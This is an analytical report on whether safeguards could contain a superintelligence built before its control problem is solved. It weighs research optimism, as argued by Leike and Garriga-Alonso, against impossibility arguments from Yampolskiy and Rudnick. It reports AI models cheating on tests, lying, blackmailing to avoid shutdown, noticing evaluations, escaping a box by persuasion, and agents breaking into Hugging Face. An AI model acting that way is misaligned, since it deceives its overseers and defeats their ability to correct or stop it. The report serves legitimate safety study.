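# Whether technical safeguards can be relied on if superintelligence is built before its control problem is solved

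## What the question is and what would count as a fallback

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet, though several companies intend to build one. Many people who build or study advanced AI accept that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. They expect research to solve this problem in time, and interim measures to keep people safe until it does. This report considers the case where research does not solve it in time, so that a superintelligence exists, or is about to, and nobody can show that it is under control.

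A club player loses to a strong chess program and cannot say beforehand which move will beat him. Everyone would be in the same position against a superintelligence, in science, business and persuasion as well as chess.

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers or humanity intend, and that people can correct it when it does not. A homeowner who hires an electrician faces a small version of this problem, because she cannot judge the wiring herself but wants the job she asked for and the ability to stop the work if it goes wrong. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes the problem as "how to control what the superintelligence would do".

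Researchers approach the control problem in two broad ways. Alignment means making a system's own goals and behaviour match what people intend. A babysitter who cares about the child is aligned with the parents, so they do not need to watch her. Capability control means limiting what a system can do, by isolation, monitoring, tripwires or shutdown, whatever its goals are. A shop that keeps little cash in the till and points a camera at it limits how much a dishonest cashier can steal, but does not make the cashier honest. A safeguard is any technical measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a system whose alignment nobody can assure. Most safeguards are forms of capability control, though alignment training also counts when nobody can confirm that it worked.

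Some readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* have doubted that alignment is hard. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the online reading group post *Superintelligence 20*, argued that a machine skilled enough to manipulate people must already understand their morality, and he could not see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. But a system could understand morality without following it, just as a con artist understands honesty. Alignment concerns what the system does with its understanding, and greater intelligence does not obviously settle that.

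### Where the question comes from

Alan Turing raised the idea of a fallback in a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and considered keeping them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if that worked, he thought, people ought to feel greatly humbled. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Historians disagree about how much of this he meant as satire. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) recounts that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought the risk lay in how hard it is to make "the purpose put into the machine" match what people actually want.

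The mathematician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often drop the proviso, as Gizmodo pointed out. The proviso is also circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already docile. Automated alignment research, the present-day plan to have AI systems do the research meant to make their successors safe, risks the same circularity.

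Bostrom divided the possible answers into capability control and motivation selection. Motivation selection means shaping the system's goals, and covers roughly what people now call alignment. Capability control includes boxing, incentives, tripwires and stunting, which means deliberately keeping the system weak or ill-informed. In remarks that appear in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said such limits could help in the initial stages of development, but that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time", since it might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

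*Superintelligence 20* summarises Bostrom's position as one on which capability control is a short-term measure. On his own wording of 2015, the short term ends at about the point where the system becomes superintelligent, rather than a few years later. Capability control could therefore help developers before they reach superintelligence, but it would not serve as a fallback afterwards.

### Why the first failure matters so much

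Engineers usually learn from failures. After an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreck, the manufacturer changes the faulty part, and later flights are safer. The writer Kevin Kelly saw no reason to treat AI differently. In comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 13*, another post from the same reading group, he called it an engineering problem. He wrote that machines will make mistakes, even big ones, but so do humans: "We keep correcting them." He added that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted.

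That last remark is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes. Kelly could fairly reply that this fits his pattern of a bad failure followed by a correction.

Bostrom claims that the pattern stops at superintelligence. People can correct a failed system only if they survive the failure and the system lets them change it. An unfriendly superintelligence, he wrote, "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences", and so it looks as though "we will only get one chance". Testing beforehand helps less than it would with an aircraft part, because a system with unwelcome goals would have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off.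 Timing is also a problem, because engineers cannot instil human values in a system too simple to represent them, and a system that is already superintelligent may resist the attempt.

The strength of this argument depends on how capability grows. If it grows in small steps, weaker systems will fail first, in ways people survive, and some of what engineers learn will carry over to stronger ones. The remaining danger is a kind of failure that first appears in a system strong enough to block the repair. Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book, thought people could still cut the power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the machine. That might work, but they would have to notice the failure in time, know which power station to shut down, and agree to do it.

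### Two claims and two objections

People who are confident that superintelligence can be managed tend to claim both that research will solve the control problem in time and that safeguards will hold if it does not. The alignment researcher Jan Leike is among those who are optimistic about the first claim. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. A better way of training honest motives is relevant to the first, and a better-isolated data centre is relevant to the second. When the claims are not kept separate, it is easy to answer doubts about the progress of research by pointing to safeguards, and vice versa.

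A fallback is what people rely on if superintelligence arrives before the control problem is solved. Only the second claim describes one. The prediction that the problem will be solved by then is not a fallback, because a fallback is for the case where that prediction is wrong. A plan to let a superintelligence finish the research qualifies only if something else restrains that system in the meantime.

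Timing rules out more candidates. Bostrom held that developers would have to put their control methods in place before the system reached superintelligence because, according to an account of his argument published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the system could afterwards have a decisive strategic advantage over human beings. *Superintelligence 13* includes the further worry that boxing, stunting and tripwires merely stall a system, so that an unconstrained rival overtakes it as soon as another developer is less careful. This may be too pessimistic, according to the same post, since a constrained system might still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable position. On either view, containing a system in one laboratory is only part of a fallback.

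Critics object to a premise behind each of these hopes, the existence assumption, which holds that the control problem has a solution that research could find. Nobody has proved that it does, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in a paper that von Wendt and Ellen summarise, argues that no solution exists. The lack of a proof does not show that he is right, since engineers have built many things without first proving them possible, but it does mean that a sensible plan should allow some chance that there is no solution. The size of that chance depends partly on what counts as a solution. Yampolskiy's version of the problem requires humanity to stay safely in control while also benefiting from a superior intelligence, which is harder to achieve than a reliable off switch and therefore less likely to be possible.

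The only-route assumption is that a technical solution is the only option worth considering, which leaves out the option of not building the system. Bostrom opens his book with a fable in which some sparrows decide to fetch an owl to help with their nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn to tame owls. The elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can come later, and the flock leaves. Two or three birds stay behind to work on the taming, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have finished. No sparrow, including Scronkfinkle, asks whether owls can be tamed at all or proposes doing without one. Yampolskiy, by contrast, thinks people should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans.

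### The chances written out

A little probability keeps the claims apart. Let R be the chance that a working solution is in use when people need it. R is the product of three chances: that a solution exists; that researchers find it in time, if it exists; and that developers recognise it and use it, if researchers find it. Let h be the chance that safeguards hold without a solution. Then, given that someone builds the system,

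chance of a good outcome = R + (1 − R)h

The first term covers the cases with a solution, and the second covers the cases without one in which the safeguards hold anyway. The numbers here are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. If the chance that a solution exists is 0.8, the chance of finding it in time is 0.5, and the chance of recognising and using it is 0.8, then R is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. With h at 0.3, the total is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.3 = 0.524. Each of the three inputs to R is at least 0.5, but their product is below a third. The safeguards contribute 0.204 of the total.

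The remaining 0.68 is a mixture of cases that ask different things of a safeguard.

| Case | Illustrative chance | What the safeguards must do |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists, researchers find it in time, and developers use it | 0.32 | Nothing essential |
| Researchers find it, but developers fail to recognise or use it | 0.08 | Hold until they do |
| A solution exists, but researchers do not find it in time | 0.40 | Hold until they find it |
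| No solution exists | 0.20 | Hold for as long as the system runs |

So h is an average over cases where the safeguards must hold for a short time and one where they must hold for a very long time. A set of safeguards with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. It might work well until a late solution arrives but badly as a permanent arrangement. Doubt that a solution exists is therefore a reason to lower h as well as R. If no solution exists, R is zero and the outcome depends entirely on h. If Bostrom is right about the genie, h is close to zero and the illustrative total falls back to about 0.32.

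People's behaviour can also link the two quantities. A developer who trusts the safeguards may build sooner, which leaves researchers less time and lowers R.

The formula makes R look better than it is in one respect, because it counts a solved control problem as a good outcome. Critch and Russell point out that society-wide harm can also come from the interaction of many systems, or from people who misuse an otherwise aligned system.

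The formula also assumes that someone builds the system. It has no term for not building, so 0.524 is not enough to decide whether to go ahead. That decision also requires a view of how things would go without a superintelligence, or with one that came later. Good had such a view. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," which Gizmodo found missing from most retellings, along with the proviso about docility. Someone who believes that sentence will accept rather poor odds, but someone who thinks humanity could manage without the machine, or could wait for it, has much less reason to accept 0.524.

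## The view that solutions will be found as research proceeds

People who expect researchers to solve the control problem in time seldom claim to have a solution already. They think researchers can reach one through a series of manageable steps. Their case has four premises:

1. AI capabilities grow in steps, without large sudden jumps.
2. Researchers can therefore study each generation of systems before anyone builds the next.
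3. The mistakes so far have been survivable, and researchers have learned from them.
4. Researchers need to align only the next system, which then helps them align its successor.

If all four hold, nobody has to align a superintelligence from scratch, because slightly weaker systems that people already trust will have done most of the alignment work by the time one exists.

Jan Leike sets out much of the case for this view in his essay *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026. He leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he is partly assessing his own team's work. He thinks the problem is not yet solved but "increasingly looks solvable".

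### Small steps and survivable mistakes

Google DeepMind's safety plan openly relies on gradual progress. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI's general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They accept that a single step from current chatbots to a system that could replace all human work would very likely bring some major problem nobody had foreseen.

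Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will grow gradually relative to the inputs to AI development, not relative to calendar time. If AI systems come to do much of the research themselves, ten years of progress could arrive in one year, even if each step is small. Gradual growth therefore gives researchers a series of systems to test, but they may not have much time with each. Shah and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and they think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, in which developers could put mitigations in place quickly whenever they needed them. For this reason they concentrate on methods that fit the way companies already train models, rather than on methods that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready.

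The plan covers systems up to about the level of the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It does not yet contain a method for superintelligence, whose new risks it leaves to future work. That is consistent, because if capabilities never jump, researchers will see superintelligence coming and can extend the plan as it gets closer.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", which contradicts Bostrom's claim that people will get only one chance. Garriga-Alonso's reason is that no single model will give anyone a decisive advantage, since each new model is expensive, improves fairly slowly during training and is only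 somewhat better than the last one.

Garriga-Alonso set out his evidence in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* In one test he cites, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers traded on inside information. He thinks the agent had reasonably inferred that the managers wanted it to. The rate of insider trading fell to nearly 0 per cent when the instructions clearly forbade it and rose to nearly 100 per cent when they clearly encouraged it. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a lie detector on a model's internal signals and then rewarded the model for passing it. The model's rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent.

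He considers the objection that models behave well only because they are still too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide their plans, since they write out much of their reasoning and nobody has seen them scheme there to take over the world. That is decent evidence about current models, but it will count for less as models become better at concealment, because their written reasoning would then look clean whether or not they were scheming.

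### What Anthropic's audits found

Leike was less confident in early 2025. Companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Several of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the models would blackmail people in test scenarios to prevent a shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries, which he now says "didn't age well".

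Leike changed his mind largely because of automated auditing. An auditing model is given a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to draw the target model into bad behaviour. A third model then judges the transcript. In these audits, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, appeared much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released on 22 May. Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, did better still. Leike rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5.

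The improvement was clearest for agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own works against the people it serves, for example by blackmailing them. Anthropic added some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. Leike reports that agentic misalignment has been "essentially 0" since Sonnet 4.5.

The models might have learned to recognise when they were being tested. Leike's team checked for this by examining the models' internal workings, and found a training dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice that it was being tested. After the team removed the dataset, the finished model noticed tests less and also misbehaved less. If the models had behaved well mainly because they noticed the tests, misbehaviour should have increased. Other parts of the training may have changed over the same period, which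 weakens the comparison, but the result still favours Leike's view that most of the progress is real.

Another problem is that Anthropic uses its audits to decide what to fix, so a good result partly reflects how well the company has fixed the faults that its own audits can find. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, though the best available. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he himself separated the methods that train a model from the methods that check whether the training worked, and warned against training on the test.

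He also qualifies what the results mean for superintelligence. He writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. They rely on this to create training data, study transcripts and judge progress. Once models act in ways people cannot follow, he expects the work to feel like improving the score on a test that nobody can see or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved. His colleague Evan Hubinger largely agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, though he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned.

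Progress may be too slow even if alignment turns out to be relatively easy. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but finds the improvement too small to match the higher stakes. For instance, if companies give a model ten times as many tasks, its rate of serious failures must fall to a tenth to keep the number of those failures the same.

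### Models that learned from human writing

Some of the optimism comes from a change in how developers make AI. In the 2010s the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nothing in that process could have taught it what people value. Language models first learn from vast quantities of human writing. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that the result "understands human values fairly innately now". Trainers can build on that understanding, though it does not ensure that the model acts on those values.

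David Dalrymple thinks the models have gone beyond understanding. Until recently he ran Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that aimed to contain untrusted AI systems and accept only outputs that came with a mathematical proof. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By July, when he appeared on Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, his estimate had fallen below 5 per cent. Much of the risk he still sees comes from other causes, such as engineered diseases and a military first strike.

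Dalrymple gave his reasons in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour. He argued that the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good, and making them more coherent. He thinks models grasped the concept of goodness somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Alfour answered that neither people nor models have yet discovered any such concept, and that models regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users and that their grasp of goodness is not robust.

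His confidence rests largely on long conversations with the models, and he admits that he "can't even transfer the evidence", so other people have little reason to adopt his number. It is still notable that he worries less about untrusted AI after spending years designing containment for it. Transformer also points out that a 5 per cent chance of extinction could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

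### Aligning only the next system

Leike accepts that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but he writes that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He argues that researchers need only build a model as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They could check its work because alignment research is their own field. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of its transcripts, so he expects an automated researcher to come from a series of small improvements. He concedes that judging which ideas are worth pursuing may be harder to automate.

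The key step in this argument is Leike's claim that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. That seems right, since a system that matches people at research should be able to find what people could find. But Leike states the existence assumption, that people could find a solution, without giving an argument for it. The audits do not provide one either, because they concern models whose work people can still read.

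In a 2023 interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that the automated researcher would begin by aligning a better version of itself, which could then tackle the problem with "even more brain power". This could relax the condition, because the solution could be beyond human reach as long as it exists and some trusted system in the sequence could find it.

Garriga-Alonso describes the same process as using an aligned model X to help supervise and align model X+1. It resembles mathematical induction, which requires a first case that holds and a step that always leads from one case to the next. Many optimists think current models are good enough to serve as the first case. The step is harder to establish, because people have so far tried it only where they could still check the result. Simon, his opponent in the debate recorded in *will we get alignment by default*, replied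 that people may get only one attempt and that current methods are too weak to scale.

Suppose, for illustration, that reaching superintelligence takes ten handovers from one system to the next, and that each preserves alignment with probability 0.95. If nobody can repair a failure, alignment lasts through all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 0.99 per handover, the figure is about 90 per cent. If the probability is 0.95 but people notice and repair half of the failures, each handover succeeds with probability 0.975, and the overall figure is about 78 per cent.

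The optimists' case therefore depends heavily on people noticing failures, which is likely to get harder as successive systems move further ahead of their overseers. A misaligned model that helps to train its successor could also pass on the fault and conceal it, even if it were not capable of taking over the world. Garriga-Alonso may be right that no single new model will give anyone a decisive advantage, but a failure could still become permanent if models keep passing it on unnoticed.

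### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, adopted a plan of this kind in 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised to work out within four years how to steer AI systems much smarter than people, and committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the deadline was a compromise, because nobody knew how much time there would be and the team wanted an ambitious target that it could still meet.

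He gave AXRP a rough timetable. By mid-2025 the team would have a good idea of which techniques could align an automated researcher. By mid-2026 it would have mostly finished building one, and it would spend the last year using that researcher to work out how to align superintelligence. The main difficulty was telling a system that really wanted to help from one that only pretended to. The team planned to look inside models for signs of deception, and to train some models to deceive in harmless ways to see whether its tests would detect the deception.

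Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, and the company disbanded their team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he is pursuing much the same idea. The plan's four-year deadline, mid-2027, has not yet passed. In January 2026, Leike described the automated researcher as "in sight" and the hard problem as unsolved. This is not a fair test of the plan, because OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to carry it out. But it does suggest that anyone who relies on future research should ask whether its funders will keep paying for it.

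### Safety learned through use

Another, more general argument is that there is no reason to hold AI to a higher safety standard than earlier technologies. People have rarely known how to make a new machine safe before they used it. Steam boilers exploded and killed people for decades while engineers learned to build better ones, and a rule that nobody could run a boiler until someone had proved it safe would have held up the railways for a long time.

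*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares AI safety with past engineering projects by person-years of effort, and judges that it looks harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It guesses that researchers have done about 10 to 20 per cent of the work, and doubts that they are on track to finish in time. The comparison treats alignment as a large but ordinary engineering job, so it is useful only if alignment researchers can learn in the same way as the engineers on those projects did.

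Engineers were able to learn from boiler explosions for several reasons. An explosion killed people nearby but left everyone else able to respond. The failure was obvious, and the wreck did not resist inspection or repair. The next boiler was similar enough to the last for the lesson to apply, and engineers had time to redesign it before boilers became much more powerful.

Most of this is true of current AI. When a chatbot lies, people can often find out, and the company can retrain it. With superintelligence, each condition is doubtful. Shah and colleagues say that people cannot wait to see severe harms happen before deciding how to prevent them, which rules out learning from accidents of that size. Subtly wrong alignment research might look successful. Lessons from weaker systems might not apply to stronger ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to be especially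 likely when systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things they can do expands so much at that point.

Researchers can make up for some of this by producing failures on purpose. In "model organisms" research, named after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study, they create misaligned behaviour in a real model under safe conditions and test ways to remove it. This works best for faults that people can already imagine and that a fairly weak model can display.

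### If no solution arrives in time

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, raised this possibility with Leike, who was still at OpenAI at the time. He recounts the exchange in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion essay that calls for a halt to AI development. Hunt asked whether such a large risk required essentially perfect solutions. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops. Hunt then asked what would happen if AI improved itself to superintelligence very quickly, before there were any strong solutions. Leike answered, "You already know the answer to this question."

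The most natural reading of the line in the critic's essay is that things would go very badly, but one line is weak evidence of what someone thinks. Leike gave a fuller answer on AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if four years passed, AI became capable enough, and the alignment work had not succeeded. Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public, and might look for a way to get more time or change its approach. He called this "a pretty high-level answer".

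Neither answer describes anything that would restrain a superintelligence. Leike expected a solution in time but had no fallback if none came. The audits, the automated researcher and the four-year plan could raise R, the chance of a working solution, but not h, the chance that safeguards hold without one.

Delay comes closest to a fallback, because it could help even if nobody had found a solution. It would require somebody to hold back a valuable system, and Leike described in the same interview how difficult that might be. He imagined a company with a system that is probably aligned, where each week of delay costs a billion dollars and a few experts who are still worried keep asking for another week. His remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment, so that the company would know whether the system was safe to release. But if the system proved unsafe, the company would still have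 to decide what to do next.

As a second line of defence, DeepMind's approach has developers monitor a model and restrict its access, to limit the harm if alignment training fails. This gives them a fallback for the systems the plan covers, but those systems stop short of superintelligence. Dalrymple hopes that a coalition of aligned AI systems would keep rogue ones in check. His idea could work even if some systems were misaligned, but only if developers had aligned many others.

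## The view that no solution exists to be found

Leike's plan can work only if the control problem has a solution, and Yampolskiy argues that it has none. He published his argument as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and revised it for a journal as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If he is right, more time or money for research cannot produce a solution.

### Classing the problem before funding it

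Yampolskiy criticizes AI safety researchers for working as though the control problem has a solution when nobody has shown that it does. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they spend resources on it.

Yampolskiy writes that a problem may be solvable, partly solvable, unsolvable or undecidable. Filtering spam is partly solvable, because a program can catch most of the junk but never all of it. Squaring a circle with ruler and compass is unsolvable, though mathematicians attempted it for about two thousand years before a proof in 1882 showed that it was impossible. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. Yampolskiy accepts that nobody knows for certain which category the control problem belongs to, but he argues that it is unsolvable.

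Yampolskiy's argument concerns the hardest version of the control problem, in which a superintelligence keeps improving itself. He chose it because a method that worked there should also work on easier versions. But even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people might still be able to control one that cannot rewrite itself, just as they can fully check a program that plays noughts and crosses. He leaves the easier cases to later work, though he expects advancing technology to eventually force people to face the hardest one.

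Researchers in other fields do not follow his rule about funding. Medical researchers look for a cure for Alzheimer's without proof that one exists, and few people think they should stop. But nobody is deliberately causing Alzheimer's in the expectation of a cure, whereas companies are trying to build superintelligence while the search for a way to control it continues. The rule is therefore more persuasive when applied to building superintelligence than to research.

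### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy asks what "control" would mean, and imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
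| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it believes she would benefit from a workout |

Explicit control leaves people in charge but is unsafe, because they give careless, ambiguous and sometimes malicious orders. Yampolskiy adds the paradox that an explicitly controlled AI ordered to disobey fails to follow the order whatever it does. This is true, yet armies control their soldiers even though a sergeant could give one the same order. The paradox shows that nothing can obey every possible order, but not that people cannot control a superintelligence.

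Under delegated control, the AI may keep the passenger healthy, but she no longer controls anything. Yampolskiy's main example is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, that an AI should carry out what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people might want things that actual people would hate, and the AI would follow the improved people's wishes. How serious this is depends on how much improvement the AI imagines. A friend who stops you from drinking sour milk is acting on what you would want if you knew it was sour, and knowing that would not make you a different person.

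Implicit and aligned control lie in between, and Yampolskiy thinks each sacrifices some safety or control to gain more of the other. He writes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." He also considers merging people with machines, but expects the human part to become a bottleneck and end up with no real influence.

Yampolskiy sets out to prove that nobody can have both complete safety and complete control with 100 per cent certainty. This is almost certainly right, but it follows from the fact that people make mistakes, and it applies equally to simple tools such as kitchen knives. Most passengers are content with less than complete control over a good taxi driver, who will refuse to stop in fast traffic but will otherwise go where they ask. Yampolskiy allows that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system could be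 very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

He makes a stronger point by comparing humanity to a baby. A baby is much better off for having far more intelligent adults look after it, but it is not in charge. Some people might happily accept that position, but it would not solve the control problem as usually understood, because a baby cannot correct its parents if they turn out to be bad.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

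Controlling a system is easier if people can understand why it acts as it does, predict what it will do, and check that it is safe. Yampolskiy argues separately that each of these abilities has limits, and these arguments make up much of his case.

He argues that nobody could fully explain a superintelligence. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so no person could hold a complete model of them. An explanation of such a mind could not always be both completely accurate and simple enough to follow. People often manage without a complete explanation, though. Anaesthetists put patients to sleep and wake them up safely, even though researchers do not fully understand how the drugs work. They can rely on the drugs because doctors have watched them work on millions of patients, and because the drugs have the same effect whether or not a doctor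 is watching. A new superintelligence with unwelcome goals would have no such track record, and it would change its behaviour when watched.

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could also make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. That is impossible, because a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

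The proof concerns particular decisions, and people can often predict an outcome without predicting the decisions that lead to it. A club player facing a chess program cannot say which move will beat him, but he can say with great confidence that he will lose. Similarly, people might be unable to follow how a superintelligence cures a disease and still be right to expect a cure. But the chess player's prediction is reliable because he knows that the program is trying to win, whereas it is in doubt whether a superintelligence would be trying to do what people want. The outcomes of its decisions could still be predictable, even if the decisions were not, as long as somebody could check its goals.

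Yampolskiy thinks a check that an AI system is safe can never be complete. Mathematicians make mistakes in proofs, engineers cannot test complicated software in every situation, and a system that rewrites itself would need a new check for each version. He also cites theorems that limit what one program can establish about another. He concludes that people could at best show that a system is probably safe.

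People use aircraft, bridges and vaccines without certain proof that they are safe, because the chance of disaster is small enough. Yampolskiy replies that when the possible harm is existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety". It is reasonable to demand a much lower chance of failure when a failure could kill everyone. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is still better than an even chance, and Yampolskiy seems to agree, since he ends by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. The harder problem is knowing whether the chance is one in a million. Aircraft regulators can draw on records of many millions of flights, but no such record will exist for the first superintelligence.

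Yampolskiy goes further and predicts that "every future safety mechanism will fall short and eventually fail in some way". That does not follow from the limits on checking, because being unable to be certain that a mechanism will work does not show that it will fail.

### An argument from the definition of superintelligence

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to reach the same conclusion by logic alone. His argument has ten steps, which come down to four:

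1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. If humans solve the control problem, at least one human can limit what a superintelligence does.
3. Only something at least as intelligent as a superintelligence can limit what it does.
4. That human would therefore be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third step. Rudnick recognizes that less intelligent things can sometimes control more intelligent ones. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, invades an ant's muscles and makes it climb a plant and bite on to a leaf, from which the fungus can infect other ants. He therefore limits his claim to superintelligence and suggests that beyond some threshold only intelligence can restrain intelligence, though he admits he does not know why such a threshold should exist.

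One of his two pieces of support is a game in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and tried, by text, to persuade a gatekeeper to let him out. The gatekeeper would receive ten dollars for keeping him in. Yudkowsky played twice, and both gatekeepers let him out. Two games with small stakes are weak evidence, but they suggest that a clever AI could persuade even a gatekeeper who fully intends to refuse.

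The other is an analogy with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any person. Rudnick says that nobody can beat it in a fair game, and that controlling a superintelligence would be a fair game played across the whole world, with the laws of physics as the only rules. He allows that a person might beat AlphaZero by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had minutes, or by using a stronger computer. But the laws of physics permit both advantages. The people who build a superintelligence choose its hardware, its training and its first position, and they would be foolish to make the game fair. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player. Perhaps no handicap would be enough against a superintelligence, but that does not follow from its definition.

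Rudnick considers the objection that people could give a system its goals before it becomes superintelligent. The system might keep those goals because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. Gandhi, for example, did not want to kill people, so he would have refused to press a button that made him want to. Rudnick answers that control counts only if it is "significant", which requires it to last as long as the system does. The system might later change its mind, or a cosmic ray might flip a bit in its memory and alter its goals. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that a superintelligence might agree to limits.

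These are fair reasons to worry that control might not last, but they do not make control logically impossible, because the goals might last. Rudnick's requirement that control be guaranteed for the whole life of the system would also rule out too much. He says that a still more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, but a cosmic ray could strike that machine too. His definition of "control" already assumes most of his conclusion.

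### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, has a theory of how control would gradually be lost. Remmelt Ellen learned it from him and has explained it to other AI safety researchers. Landry and Ellen imagine machinery that runs its own mines, factories and power stations and no longer needs people. Its parts wear out and it has to replace them, but the new parts and programs differ slightly from the old. The ones whose side effects help them last or spread become more common through natural selection, even if no machine wants anything.

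Landry and Ellen then point out that machines and people thrive in different conditions. People need oxygen, water and something near room temperature. Computer chips do not need oxygen, work well in the cold, and are made in factories that use great heat and poisonous chemicals. They argue that over many generations the machinery would change the Earth to suit itself, and that people would die out even if the first machines were friendly. Landry thinks this would take less than 500 years.

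Ellen rejects the reply that a friendly superintelligence would see the danger and prevent it, arguing that any controller has to sense what is happening, compare it with what should happen, and correct the difference. The controller can follow only a tiny part of the effects its machinery has on the world, while selection works through all of them.

But a controller may not need to follow every effect if it can catch the dangerous ones before they grow. The human body cannot track every molecule inside it, yet it suppresses most of its faulty cells for decades. It eventually fails, and many people die of cancer. Machines might do better by comparing their programs with many protected copies and using several safeguards that would all have to fail together. Ellen thinks this redundancy works when engineers know what can go wrong, but that machinery that kept redesigning itself would keep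 producing faults nobody had planned for.

Critics also point to examples of deliberate restraint, such as Hindus in India, who have protected cattle for many centuries although they could have eaten them. Ellen replies that nearly every group of machines would have to show such restraint, because a single group that kept expanding could destroy the conditions people need.

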